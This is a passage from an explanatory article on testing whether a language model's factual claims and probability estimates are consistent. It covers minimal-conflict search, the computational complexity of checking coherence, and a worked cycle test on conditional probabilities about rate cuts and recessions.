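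Their practical method searches for the smallest conflicts, meaning inconsistent groups of statements that become consistent if any one statement is removed. To find one, it splits an inconsistent set in half, tests the parts against the remaining statements, and keeps narrowing the search. It then removes a few statements, including at least one from each conflict it found, and checks again. On sets of 30 statements from the fact-checking dataset VitaminC, DeepSeek-R1 kept 99% of the statements it should have kept, compared with 73% when it had to pick out a consistent set in one step. However, every planted conflict in those sets involved just two statements, so the result doesn't show how well the method finds larger ones. The method also handles only facts, not probabilities.

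Checking probabilities for coherence is no easier. Thirty yes-or-no events can combine into more than a billion outcomes, and the linear program behind Andrews' penalty needs a row for each. Dragonevskiy notes that checking full coherence is NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method is known. Checking every group of related statements up to a fixed size, such as three, is manageable. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, had already relaxed the standard. Its criterion allows a good reasoner's probabilities to be temporarily incoherent, as long as no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a finite amount.

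Proving that answers conflict can be much easier than proving that they don't. Emerson (2026), in *On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions*, uses a test that needs only conditional answers. Suppose a model says the following:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| A recession supposing a cut | 0.50 |
| A recession supposing no cut | 0.20 |
| A cut supposing a recession | 0.80 |
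| A cut supposing no recession | 0.30 |

The test multiplies four conditional probabilities that form a cycle, then does the same in the opposite direction:

P(cut given recession) × P(recession given no cut) × P(no cut given no recession) × P(no recession given cut) = 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.056

P(recession given cut) × P(cut given no recession) × P(no recession given no cut) × P(no cut given recession) = 0.50 × 0.30 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.024

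If a joint distribution agreed with the answers, the two products would be equal, because multiplying either one by the unconditional probabilities of a cut, no cut, a recession and no recession would give the product of the four inner cells in the first section's table. The products are 0.056 and 0.024, so no joint distribution can agree with the answers, whatever unconditional probabilities the model gives.

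The conflict is easier to see in odds. A cut multiplies the odds of a recession by 4, from 0.25 to 1. A recession should then also multiply the odds of a cut by 4, but in this model it multiplies them by 9.3. If the model gave the coherent probabilities for a cut, 0.625 with a recession and 0.294 without one, both products would be 0.044. The test would not detect the original model's error, because that model's 0.45 was an unconditional answer, which the cycle doesn't use.

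Checking a failed cycle is quick, but finding one may take a long search. Suppose the condition and the outcome each describe a combination of ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possibilities on each side. If no probability is zero, checking 1,023 × 1,023 cycles, or about a million, settles whether a joint distribution exists. With 20 facts on each side, it takes about 1.1 trillion. Emerson proves that the problem is co-NP-complete when no probability is zero, so no known method can always rule out a conflict in polynomial time. If some probabilities are zero, both products can be zero in every four-term cycle even though the answers conflict, so the examiner has to check longer cycles. Emerson proves that this version is PSPACE-complete, which researchers generally believe is harder.

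An examiner can still test a random sample of cycles. If 1% of them fail, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in a million fails, the chance is 0.03%. Sampling can therefore show that conflicts are rare, but it would almost certainly miss conflicts confined to a few subjects, unless the examiner knew which subjects to test.
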